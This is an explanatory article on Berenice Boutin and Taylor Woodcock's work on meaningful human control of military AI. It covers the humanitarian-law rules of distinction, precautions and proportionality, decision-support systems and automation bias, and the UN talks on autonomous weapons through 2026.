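# Berenice Boutin and Taylor Woodcock on Meaningful Human Control of Military AI under International Law

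## The authors, their chapter and the law it builds on

Meaningful human control (MHC) is the idea that people must keep real, not merely formal, control over what military artificial intelligence does. In *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024), a chapter in a handbook on AI and warfare, the international lawyers Berenice Boutin and Taylor Woodcock argue that the idea must be made more precise to support existing law, and that it should cover military AI in general, not only autonomous weapons. They also want more of this control exercised early, by building legal obligations into systems before anyone uses them, an approach they call "compliance by design".

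### Two researchers and a project

Both authors work at the Asser Institute, a centre for research on international law in The Hague. Boutin, a senior researcher, worked on the law of responsibility before turning to military AI. According to the Asser Institute's *Dr Berenice Boutin*, she received her doctorate in Amsterdam in 2015 for a thesis on how to allocate responsibility when states conduct joint military operations. In 2018 and 2019 she studied how increasingly autonomous military technology affects state responsibility, the rules on when a state answers for a breach of international law and what it then owes.

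Woodcock is an Australian with degrees from Deakin University in Melbourne and from Leiden. She wrote her doctoral thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), at the Asser Institute and the University of Amsterdam, and defended it on 25 March 2026. Boutin was her co-supervisor, alongside Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, and Tom van Engers, a professor of legal knowledge management (University of Amsterdam, *Mens-machine-interacties in machine learning*, 2026). The chapter is thus by a project leader and a doctoral candidate, each of whom has also worked alone on part of its subject. Boutin published an article on state responsibility for military AI in 2023. In her thesis, Woodcock examined how the use of a technology changes the legal assessments that soldiers make, rather than the usual question of whether the technology is lawful.

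Boutin and Woodcock came together through the DILEMA project (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence). Boutin led the project, which the Dutch Research Council funded and which ran from September 2020 to the end of 2024. The Asser Institute's *About the Project* describes a plan in three steps. The team would first establish why human control over military technology matters. It would then work out where people must keep a role, with what degree of control, at which stages and over which military functions. Finally, it would address the technical question of how to keep systems within those limits. Computer scientists and a philosopher of technology worked on this with the lawyers. The chapter follows much the same order on a smaller scale, from the nature and purpose of MHC to ways of putting it into practice.

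Boutin and Woodcock first released the text as a research paper, which the Asser Institute's *New research papers artificial intelligence and warfare* (2022) lists with the date 11 May 2022. It could be downloaded that month from SSRN, an online archive for papers in law and the social sciences. Edward Elgar published it in 2024 as the ninth chapter (pages 179 to 196) of the *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*. The abstract hardly changed between the two versions, so the core of the argument predates the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The handbook's editors, Robin Geiß and Henning Lahmann (2024), make a fairly modest claim for compliance by design in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, describing it as Boutin and Woodcock's proposal for "one feasible pathway" to workable human control.

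### Three rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how armed forces fight and protects people who are not fighting. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and that most states have joined. Three of the treaty's rules come up in almost every discussion of military AI.

Distinction is the rule that forces may attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects (Articles 48, 51 and 52). A building counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Suppose a patrol comes under mortar fire from near a school. If the mortar crew is firing from the school, the building may have become a lawful target. If the patrol cannot tell, Article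 52(3) requires it to presume that the school is not being used for military action. Article 50 likewise treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian.

Precautions, under Article 57, are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. The article requires "constant care" throughout military operations. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that minimize incidental harm. An officer who wants to destroy an ammunition depot beside a market might therefore use a smaller bomb and strike at night, when the stalls are empty. The duty continues after the order is given. If it becomes apparent before the bomb falls that the depot now houses displaced families and no ammunition, the officer must call off the attack.

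Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Article 51(5)(b), which Article 57 repeats as a duty on planners). A sniper on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but destroying the whole block with its residents inside to kill that sniper would almost certainly be unlawful. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged on what a commander could reasonably foresee with the information available beforehand, so a strike does not become disproportionate because it caused harm that no one could have foreseen. The rule also permits some civilian deaths. Woodcock remarked that IHL "also tolerates a lot of harm" in a University of Amsterdam interview published as *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026).

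### Speed limits and "excessive" harm

Lawyers sometimes distinguish rules, in a narrow sense, from standards, and much of the difficulty with military AI starts from that distinction. A speed limit is a rule. If the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, a roadside camera can establish that a driver doing 62 has broken it, and nobody has to assess how well the person was driving. A duty to drive "with reasonable care" is a standard, so somebody has to judge whether the driver took enough care given the rain, the traffic and the children on the pavement.

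Woodcock (2023), in *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard*, classes proportionality as a standard. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive", and it could hardly give one, because there is no common unit for comparing, say, a family's lives with the capture of a bridge. Lawyers instead use the test of the reasonable military commander, someone with ordinary military training and experience who makes sensible use of the available information. Two such commanders may disagree about the same strike and both stay within the law. The standard still has outer limits, as the apartment block shows.

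The other two obligations combine firm rules with open terms. The ban on attacking civilians is about as firm as a legal rule can be, but a soldier applying it has to decide whether an advantage is "definite", and which precautions are "feasible" depends on time, equipment and danger. In the University of Amsterdam interview, Woodcock argues that open terms gain their meaning through interpretation, in the daily work of those who apply them, so a tool that changes how commanders work may also change what counts as reasonable. Open terms pose a more immediate problem for engineers. A programmer can copy a speed limit directly into software, but someone would have to decide what "excessive" means before a programmer could code it.

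### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some warships carry anti-missile guns that fire automatically at incoming threats, within tight limits of place and time. A decision-support system (DSS) gives military staff information or recommendations but does not itself use force. For example, it might scan hours of drone footage and mark one truck as a probable rocket launcher, and an officer then decides whether to strike.

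For years, lawyers and diplomats focused mainly on the weapons. Geiß and Lahmann describe a common scale with four degrees of human control. Under direct control, a person steers constantly. Under shared control, the machine handles some functions alone, like a drone that navigates by itself but cannot fire without its operator. Under supervisory control, the machine does the whole task while a person watches and can step in. A fully autonomous system operates without any human involvement. A DSS is hard to place on this scale. A person takes every decision to use force, so the system appears to leave human control unchanged, even if that person never saw the footage and knows the truck only as a mark on a screen.

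This is the main reason for treating the two together, and Boutin and Woodcock say in their abstract that MHC must deal with military AI "broadly construed". Woodcock also gave a practical reason in an interview with the Asser Institute (2023). The intergovernmental talks in Geneva dealt only with autonomous weapons, while armed forces adopted software with far fewer obstacles and less scrutiny than it warranted. Demand for it is also strong. Modern sensors produce more data than any staff can read, and Geiß and Lahmann expect militaries to depend increasingly on AI to turn those data into usable intelligence. IHL places its duties on people, and a person using a DSS still makes the decision, so the software doesn't change who bears the duty. But whether that person can still carry it out depends partly on how the software works.

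Many of these systems use machine learning. Developers give a program many labelled examples, rather than a written description of what a rocket launcher looks like, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its guesses match the labels. When it receives a new image, it calculates how well the image fits the statistical patterns it has learned and returns a probability. A person might not consider those patterns relevant. In the University of Amsterdam interview, Woodcock gives the example of a system that was very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs, but was found to rely only on the snow in the background. Usually people cannot find out what an output is based on, because the basis is spread across all those numbers, few of which correspond to anything with a name. Even experts may be unable to explain why a system produced a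 particular result, which is why such systems are called "black boxes". A high accuracy score offers limited reassurance because it measures performance under test conditions, and the system that relied on snow would have scored well as long as the test wolves stood in snow too.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a small British organisation. Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes founded it in 2011, according to *Article 36*, an entry in UIA's directory of international organisations. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. In April 2013 it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition against fully autonomous weapons, and published *Killer Robots*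 (2013), a paper on British policy.

That policy was inconsistent. A minister had just assured the House of Lords that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors, without consulting a human superior. The note called this "entirely legal" provided that the system assessed the principles of IHL properly. Article 36 welcomed the minister's promise and took it to rule out fully autonomous weapons, but argued that the doctrine note cast doubt on it and that the government had to explain what "human control" meant. A human would set some parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission. The group did not accept that this alone was enough, and used the word "meaningful" to distinguish control that was sufficient from control that was not.

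The group asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and set out what this required. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects of the weapon. A person would have to take a positive step to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome. These demands rested on a view of law close to the one Woodcock later developed. The group argued that nobody can state where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies, so IHL depends on the moral judgement of individual people, and machines that made such judgements would change the law itself. It also conceded that existing law did not explicitly require MHC, a point still in dispute, and called for a new treaty.

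From there the phrase moved into the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. It was already prominent at the 2014 expert meeting, and Article 36 pressed governments to explain how they ensured control over their existing weapons. For the April 2016 meeting, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without real awareness of the situation, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. Although Roff and Moyes were writing about weapons, their second premise applies equally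 to an inattentive user of a DSS.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because it was vague. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that its supporters had left the particulars open to encourage conversation and agreement. But UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed early on in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that speakers had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so that one might mean control over a weapon system, another control over its critical functions and a third control over each attack. In 2022, Boutin and Woodcock still found the concept "relatively indeterminate and difficult to operationalize".

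## What meaningful human control is, and whether the law already requires it

In *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, Boutin and Woodcock call MHC a "key frame of reference" that people use both to describe the difficulties of military AI and to look for solutions. A frame of reference isn't a rule that an army can break, so a court cannot decide whether an army had MHC over its drones until someone turns the phrase into conditions that an army either meets or fails. This is why the notion has been criticised as too indeterminate to put into practice, and why the Asser Institute describes the two lawyers as setting out to "problematise reliance" on it.

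Boutin and Woodcock's remedy starts from the view that meaningful human control should support existing law, whereas many campaigners want it to fill a gap in the law through a new treaty. They treat control as a means for commanders to carry out the duties they already have. Pressing a button without thinking, which Roff and Moyes had already ruled out, does not count as meaningful control on this approach because it doesn't help anyone tell a fighter from a civilian.

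The chapter then relates control to human agency, which means taking a real part in a decision while it is still open, and to responsibility, which means answering for it afterwards. The same person does not always have both. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike, and who sees only coordinates and a score, may well answer for the result because she gave the order, even though she contributed little to it. The engineer who chose the score at which the software flags a target contributed a good deal but may never appear in an inquiry. To be useful to lawyers, MHC has to cover both problems.

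This purpose also explains why Boutin and Woodcock want MHC to apply beyond AWS. They write of military decisions "mediated" by AI, meaning that the technology comes between people and what they have to judge. Control here means being able to apply the law, and that can depend on a DSS as much as on a weapon, as well as on choices engineers and buyers made long before anyone used the system.

### Three other accounts

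Other writers have tried to define meaningful human control, and they disagree about what kind of thing it is. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* distinguishes scholars who treat it as a moral imperative, grounded in human dignity, from others who treat it as an operational matter. One example helps to compare the accounts. A commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, to destroy mobile radars in a valley over the next two hours.

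In *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini start from the reasons for wanting human control and derive three functions that humans must perform. A person has to act as a fail-safe, able to notice that the drone has fixed on a school bus with an aerial on its roof and to stop the attack. A person has to be involved closely enough that it is fair to hold them accountable for a breach. And the decision to kill the radar crew has to be made by a moral agent, which a machine is not. The fail-safe matters less as machines improve, but the demand for a moral agent would remain even if the drone never made a mistake. Amoroso and Tamburrini also raise the practical problems of how to guarantee that human involvement is of good quality and which powers to reserve for human operators.

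For *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Jonathan Kwik collected official statements, policy papers and academic articles from 2013 to 2021 and found five common elements. Awareness means that the commander knows how the drone behaves and what is in the valley. "Weaponeering" means matching the weapon and its settings to the target. Context control means limiting where, when and in what surroundings the drone operates. Prediction means being able to foresee its effects reasonably well, and accountability means that somebody answers for them. Most of this work comes before the launch, so a commander who had done it properly might have MHC over a drone that nobody was watching.

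Merel Ekelhof doubts that control in modern war ever rested with one person. Geiß and Lahmann placed her chapter directly before Boutin and Woodcock's in the handbook, and describe it as an attempt to reappraise what people expect of human control in light of how armed forces actually select targets. A large military divides that work among many people: commanders set objectives, analysts develop targets, lawyers advise, planners choose weapons, crews carry out the mission and others assess the damage. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb at coordinates prepared days earlier may never see the building, yet few would say the bomb was outside human control. On Ekelhof's account, the requirement of human control therefore applies to the organisation as a whole rather than only the drone's operator. The weakness is that everyone may do their own part properly without anyone understanding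 the whole operation.

Boutin and Woodcock are closer to Kwik and Ekelhof than to anyone who wants a human to trigger each attack. But they extend human control to an earlier stage than either Kwik or Ekelhof does, when a system is still being developed. None of the accounts settles whether the law already requires any of this.

### Whether humanitarian law already demands human judgement

Lawyers who think the law already requires meaningful human control usually reason from three premises. The first is that IHL addresses people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for example, places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Few dispute this premise. Even the US Department of Defense, which does not favour a new treaty, accepts in its law of war manual that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons. The second premise is that some of these duties call for discretion,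 because applying terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" takes judgement. The third is that whoever is given this discretion must exercise it personally. If all three hold, a commander cannot lawfully hand the judgement over to a machine.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that discretion is personal, meaning that whoever the law entrusts with a decision must make it themselves. A landlord who must keep a roof sound may hire a roofer, because only the result matters, but a judge may not hire a cleverer lawyer to decide a case. Article 57 contains duties that resemble each. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify targets, and they have long relied on scouts, radar and analysts for that. But they must also "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack if they expect excessive harm to civilians, and this duty concerns the decision itself. The duty to cancel an attack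 that turns out to be unlawful does not specify who must cancel it, so an automatic abort might satisfy it.

Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor and former army lawyer, denied in 2020 that IHL contains any requirement of human judgement. No treaty includes one, and in his view states have not accepted one as custom. He also thinks it would be a bad rule, because people in combat are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful, and they make mistakes. If a machine could comply with the law more reliably, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

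The treaties' silence on whether a human must decide is weaker evidence than Jensen needs, because diplomats in 1977 had little reason to specify a human when nothing else could decide. His point about error is better, but it is stronger for recognising targets than for weighing lives against military advantage. Engineers can test whether a system mistakes tractors for rocket launchers, because each test picture has a right answer. There are no such agreed answers for what counts as "excessive", so it is hard to see how anyone would show that a machine judges it better than a careful officer.

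Even a lawyer who rejects Jensen's view has to concede that a commander may sometimes be able to make every assessment the law requires before launch. She may be able to if the valley is empty desert and the drone's fuel limits it to two hours, but not if a refugee column could enter the valley in the second hour. Existing law thus supports a narrower requirement than many statements of MHC. A person must make the assessment with adequate information, and it must still hold when the weapon strikes. IHL does not obviously require that person to watch the screen or to approve each target separately.

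Tim McFarland and Jai Galliott object to the terms of the debate because talk of MHC suggests that control passes from people to the machine as autonomy grows. They see the machine as a means for people to exercise control. A computer does what its software makes it do, people write and install that software, and a commander who activates the weapon relies on their work. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly argues that people can use such systems to extend their will while keeping both control and responsibility.

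This correction is useful, but it fits some machines better than others. An anti-missile gun that fires at anything above a certain speed follows an instruction that an engineer can read. A system trained by machine learning may pick out targets on a basis that none of its developers intended, like the one that relied on snow. People then caused what the weapon did but could not foresee it, and commanders need foresight to comply with IHL. McFarland and Galliott's point also helps the case for compliance by design, whether or not they intended it to. If control runs through developers, lawyers who look only at the commander will miss decisions made earlier, during development.

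### Restraint that the law does not demand

Everyone in that dispute assumes that the aim is compliance with the law, but Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, grounds the need for human control in the human capacity to hold back when the law would allow force. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter who is eating, asleep or running away, but soldiers often don't. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, recalled having a clear shot at a man running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. A weapon that followed IHL perfectly would have fired, but Orwell did not, because a man in that state seemed to him a fellow creature and no longer a "Fascist".

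This argument concerns a machine that works exactly as intended, so better engineering doesn't answer it. One reply is that people also break the law, out of hatred or fear, and an army might gain more from a machine that never commits a massacre than it loses in occasional mercy. Another is that commanders often order their troops to use less force than the law allows, and could build the same restraint into a weapon. But they would have to think of each case beforehand, and Orwell's reason for not firing was the sort that occurs to someone on the spot.

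The argument also has a different legal standing from the one about Article 57. Nobody breaches IHL by declining to show mercy, so the value of mercy cannot show that IHL already requires a human decision, though it gives states a reason to adopt that requirement. Shany adds an analysis of how IHL and human rights law intersect for AWS, and considers how far the argument applies to other military AI. A DSS leaves a person able to hold back, at least in principle, but the way the software presents the target determines whether that person has time to do so or ever sees anything that might prompt it.

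### Woodcock's turn to interaction

Woodcock's 2026 thesis starts from the limits of meaningful human control and moves to an "interactional" view of human agency. The word "control" suggests a fixed amount of power divided between a person and a machine, while the interactional view is about what happens between the two.

An analyst who works for a year with software that marks trucks as probable rocket launchers can overrule it whenever she likes, so by most definitions she has control. But she may come to look at trucks differently, noticing the features the software responds to and overlooking others. That would change her part in interpreting the situation, and so in applying the law to it. Woodcock calls this kind of involvement in a practice "agency", and it can shrink even if the analyst keeps all her formal powers.

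This takes up the chapter's remark that AI "mediates" military decisions, and it suits DSS much better than a test of who pressed the button. But it is much harder to say at what point an interaction becomes unlawful, and diplomats drafting a treaty need such a point. Although MHC is vague, it could at least provide a line that a state might cross.

### The United Nations talks at the end of 2026

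The wording on control has shifted several times in the Geneva talks. The September 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegations were still debating what it meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Paragraph 36 of the August 2026 draft required human judgement and control. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed the specific measures in that paragraph as practical guidance. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the text to keep several safeguards, including the ability to deactivate the weapon and an assurance that only a human can change a system's targets and mission parameters. It also urged delegations to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

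The group of government experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Delegations settled on the phrase "control and human judgment", which omits "meaningful" and applies "human" only to judgment. A government could now argue that a software limit on where a weapon may fly counts as control.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said the purpose of control and human judgement was to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Boutin and Woodcock had given MHC much the same purpose four years earlier. The delegations disagreed about what follows from that purpose. Before the adoption, according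 to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not call for constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Both Jensen and a lawyer who believes that IHL already requires human judgement could accept the statement about legal standards, so it does not settle their dispute.

Other governments interpreted the outcome differently. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said human control was important for compliance with IHL, but it wanted each state to choose the forms and methods and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes to the text and the deletion of important paragraphs, but still considered it a solid basis for negotiating a protocol. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*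 (2026) reached a similar judgement. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

The text also leaves out most of what Boutin and Woodcock wanted MHC to cover. In the December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The chair later explained that this depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The characterisation therefore covers a weapon whose makers meant its autonomous mode only as a backup, but not a program that recommends targets and leaves the attack to a person.

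The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots' count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that many other states also supported such rules. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

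## Human judgement when AI supports a targeting decision

Woodcock's article on proportionality, published online in 2023 and in print in 2024, is about the advisory programs that the Geneva experts left out of their characterisation. She asks whether a commander who uses a DSS can still assess proportionality as IHL requires. She also considers the commander's legal advisers and staff, because she thinks people make such judgements together, in an institution that has taught them what counts as reasonable.

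She distinguishes two kinds of software. A recommendation system would give a verdict on the attack, such as a 90% probability that bombing a certain bridge is proportionate. An information system supplies facts that help the commander reach a verdict, such as how many people cross the bridge at noon. Recommendation systems were hypothetical when she wrote. She assumed for the sake of argument that someone could build one and set aside how. A separate project to model proportionality computationally has taken up that question. Information systems already exist. Armed forces have long used computer programs to estimate collateral damage, and the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes machine-learning tools that combine data on urban density with the location of critical infrastructure.

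### A verdict from a machine

Woodcock considers recommendation systems unfit for their purpose because their way of reaching an answer would differ from legal reasoning. She describes proportionality judgements as contextual, qualitative and value-laden.

The judgement is contextual because it depends on the circumstances of the particular attack. Whether to strike a base beside a power station may depend on what the base is doing that week and how long the hospitals can run on generators. A trained system would instead match the case to patterns in earlier data, whether or not those patterns were legally relevant. Woodcock doubts that more data would solve this, since commanders also draw on their understanding of the conflict and of their own army's aims and limits. Lawyers also reason from earlier cases, but they can say which feature of a case made the difference and drop a comparison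 that doesn't apply.

Harm and advantage have no common unit, so the judgement is qualitative. Commanders rely on a sense of what is reasonable that they learn from training, experience and one another. Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, challenge this contrast between law and computation. They argue that proportionality thinking and AI both build on cost-benefit analysis, which they trace from American law into American warfare and then into IHL. If they are right, the software would reinforce how armed forces already think, and Woodcock would be defending proportionality as lawyers describe it more than as armies practise it.

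Finally, the judgement is value-laden because deciding what is "excessive" requires valuing human life. Woodcock argues that people can value life because they are sentient and mortal. She finds legal support in the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" in situations no treaty covers. The International Court of Justice declined to hold nuclear weapons illegal based on that clause alone, and Woodcock uses it only to help interpret the proportionality rule.

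This last argument depends least on the state of the technology, because better engineering would not make a system mortal. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) nevertheless summarises the article as finding that these systems "currently lack the capacity" for such judgements, which suggests that a better system might qualify one day. A recommendation still leaves the decision to a commander. Woodcock's argument is strong if the commander relies on the recommendation, but much weaker if the commander weighs the lives first and consults the system afterwards as a check, unless people who see such a number cannot help relying on it.

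Woodcock's argument about context has aged more. Her 2023 account of machine learning relies heavily on a 2018 critique of deep learning and describes systems that cannot go beyond the correlations in their training data. Large language models, which she mentions only briefly, can take a written account of a strike and discuss which facts matter. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, replies that studies find such models often miss subtle contextual meaning, but such findings go out of date quickly. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, offer a version of the worry that may last longer. They accept that these systems can match or exceed people on average, but argue that they also make errors that look nonsensical to a person, because they output the most likely prediction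 given their training data.

### Facts that arrive already sorted

An information system can distort a targeting decision even though the commander does all the weighing, because the commander can weigh only what the software presents. Woodcock identifies unreliability, bias and opacity as three ways this can happen.

A system that did well in tests may do badly in a war, where conditions change and unusual cases may matter most. Armies might also find it too costly to collect and label examples of every situation their troops could meet. An enemy can exploit these weaknesses. Researchers once made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle, and a similar trick could make a system mistake civilians for fighters.

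Bias can come from the world that the data record, from the people who label the data, or from the algorithm, which compresses the data and may exaggerate the other two biases. The University of Amsterdam interview with Woodcock gives the example that a system is more likely to identify a middle-aged man walking down a road as a target than a woman on the same road. Users add their own biases, such as noticing only information that confirms what they already believed.

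Opacity makes the other two problems harder to detect. A commander who doesn't know why the software marked a house as empty can't tell how much weight to give the mark. Investigators will also find it harder to establish afterwards why the commander thought the attack was proportionate. Woodcock says commanders need at least a basic understanding of how the system works, an explanation of why it produced the particular output, and a justification of how they used it. She does not expect them to master the engineering. If nobody can explain a particular output of a "black box", a strict reading of the requirement for an explanation would keep many machine-learning systems out of proportionality assessments.

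Woodcock's main example is a tool that reports whether civilians are present in an area. It might also sort people into civilians and fighters, or identify civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting and so lose their protection while they do so. If the tool wrongly counts a civilian as a fighter, that person is left out of the expected civilian harm. Woodcock compares this with "signature" strikes, in which forces selected people by their behaviour, for instance men of a certain age carrying arms in a certain place. If the training data come from such operations, the tool may reproduce the same assumptions, and its opacity would keep the commander from noticing.

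Even an accurate detector can mislead when fighters are rare. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 20 fighters, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians.

| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilians | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 68 people, and only 19 of them, or 28%, are fighters. An officer who knows only that the tool is "95% accurate" might assume that nearly all 68 are. A house with ten flagged people in it would contain, on average, about three fighters and seven civilians, so the officer would overestimate the military advantage of attacking it and underestimate the civilian harm. If half the town were fighters, about 95% of the people flagged would be fighters. A commander can therefore learn little from an accuracy rate without an estimate of how many fighters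 are present, which is often what the commander wanted the tool to find out.

### Approving what one cannot check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin explains that AI processes so much data so quickly that an operator may have the formal power to approve or reject a recommendation but no real capacity to evaluate it, and so tends to follow it. This is a worse problem than the laziness or excessive trust usually blamed for automation bias. Telling the operator to pay more attention would achieve little, because the operator has nothing to check the recommendation against.

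Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, add workplace pressures. Operators will take the blame personally if they override the system and are wrong, but can blame the system if they follow a bad recommendation. Superiors may also reward speed. Their main example is Israel's alleged use of DSS in Gaza, which they take from reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call. Anonymous sources told the reporters that target production had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated. One source said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was male.

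Amoroso and colleagues conclude that this practice violated the duty to take precautions. If the reports are accurate, that seems right, since checking someone's sex does almost nothing to verify that they are a fighter. But the conclusion relies on journalism with unnamed sources. The army's commanders also reportedly wanted the checks to be fast, so the reports don't show how much of the haste came from the software.

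The chapter also considers nuclear early warning, where the time pressure is not a choice. A nuclear missile may take less than 30 minutes to arrive, and supporters of AI hope that faster detection would give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that someone would have to verify the alarm, given the consequences of a false one, and that this could use up all the time saved. They propose a test for DSS in general, which would extend MHC from weapons to advice, and which an operator with 20 seconds would fail on nearly every point. People must be able to assess whether the system's perceptions are true, form a considered judgement of its recommendations, foresee the effects of acting on them, and filter out what they do not accept.

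### How the law itself may shift

Woodcock's 2026 thesis looks beyond the single decision and replaces "control" with an interactional view of agency. Staff who keep the power to decide still decide within a "choice architecture", the options and facts that the software arranges for them. *Human-machine (learning) interactions* finds that machine learning can change legal assessments in three ways.

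AI can place facts in a new context. Where an analyst would see a man visit a house once, software may present the visit as part of a statistical pattern, and a statistically meaningful pattern need not be legally relevant. AI can also attach numbers to qualitative standards, so that people debate a score instead of whether harm is excessive. And it can reshape legal categories through what Woodcock calls "statistical normalisation". If a system sorts people into civilians and fighters every day, its users may come to think of a fighter as someone who resembles the people it usually flags, although IHL defines the category by membership and conduct.

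In her University of Amsterdam interview, Woodcock applies this to mistakes. The law judges a decision on the information available at the time, so a soldier who attacks the wrong target has not necessarily broken it. Machine learning always has a margin of error, and a commander usually can't foresee which outputs will be wrong. Woodcock worries that such errors will therefore come to count as reasonable. If a system were right about nine in ten of the people it flagged, each wrongful death might pass as an honest mistake, even though everyone knew beforehand that about one target in ten would be a civilian.

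Amoroso and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar number. They argue that an army which knows its error rate is about 10%, as reported in Gaza, accepts the virtual certainty of hitting people it may not target, and so breaches the law. But informants and aerial photographs are also wrong some of the time, and lawyers do not normally treat every army that uses them as accepting the resulting deaths. For the argument to work, a known error rate must become unlawful at some point, and IHL sets no maximum failure rate.

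Woodcock also wants commanders to remain able to hesitate before a strike. Pausing allows them to draw on experience, intuition and values, and she says the speed of AI can take away the chance to do so.

### Whether machines would do better

Soldiers who have time to hesitate still make terrible mistakes. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller argued that the debate about autonomous weapons had focused on the limits of machines and neglected those of people. They describe how American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group cutting grass with sickles in an area where enemy forces had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and they mistook the women and girls for men because they were carrying the grass in their headscarves instead of wearing them. The soldiers killed one and wounded four, all between six and seventeen years old. A machine would not have been primed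 to see an enemy. Trabucco and Heller also cite a finding that misidentification by people caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan.

They say that whether machines are better is still an open empirical question, and propose to answer it by breaking each legal rule into mental tasks and comparing how well soldiers and machines perform them. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, adds that a state should have to show that its weapon complies at least as well as soldiers in the situation at hand, which may never happen for close fighting in cities. He also complains that critics assert, without explaining why, that IHL always needs human judgement. In his view, much of the law depends on visible facts, such as a uniform or raised hands, that a machine could learn to recognise.

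In her article, Woodcock had objected that the 2022 argument treats an algorithm's output as equivalent to human judgement, obscures commanders' continuing responsibility for applying the law, and reduces IHL to its effects. IHL aims to limit harm partly through open standards that require a certain quality of decision-making. She later wrote a chapter on the subject with Klaudia Klonowska, another researcher from the DILEMA project. The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025) describes the chapter as arguing that framing the issue as a contest between humans and AI overlooks how the two interact, and that the usual measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations.

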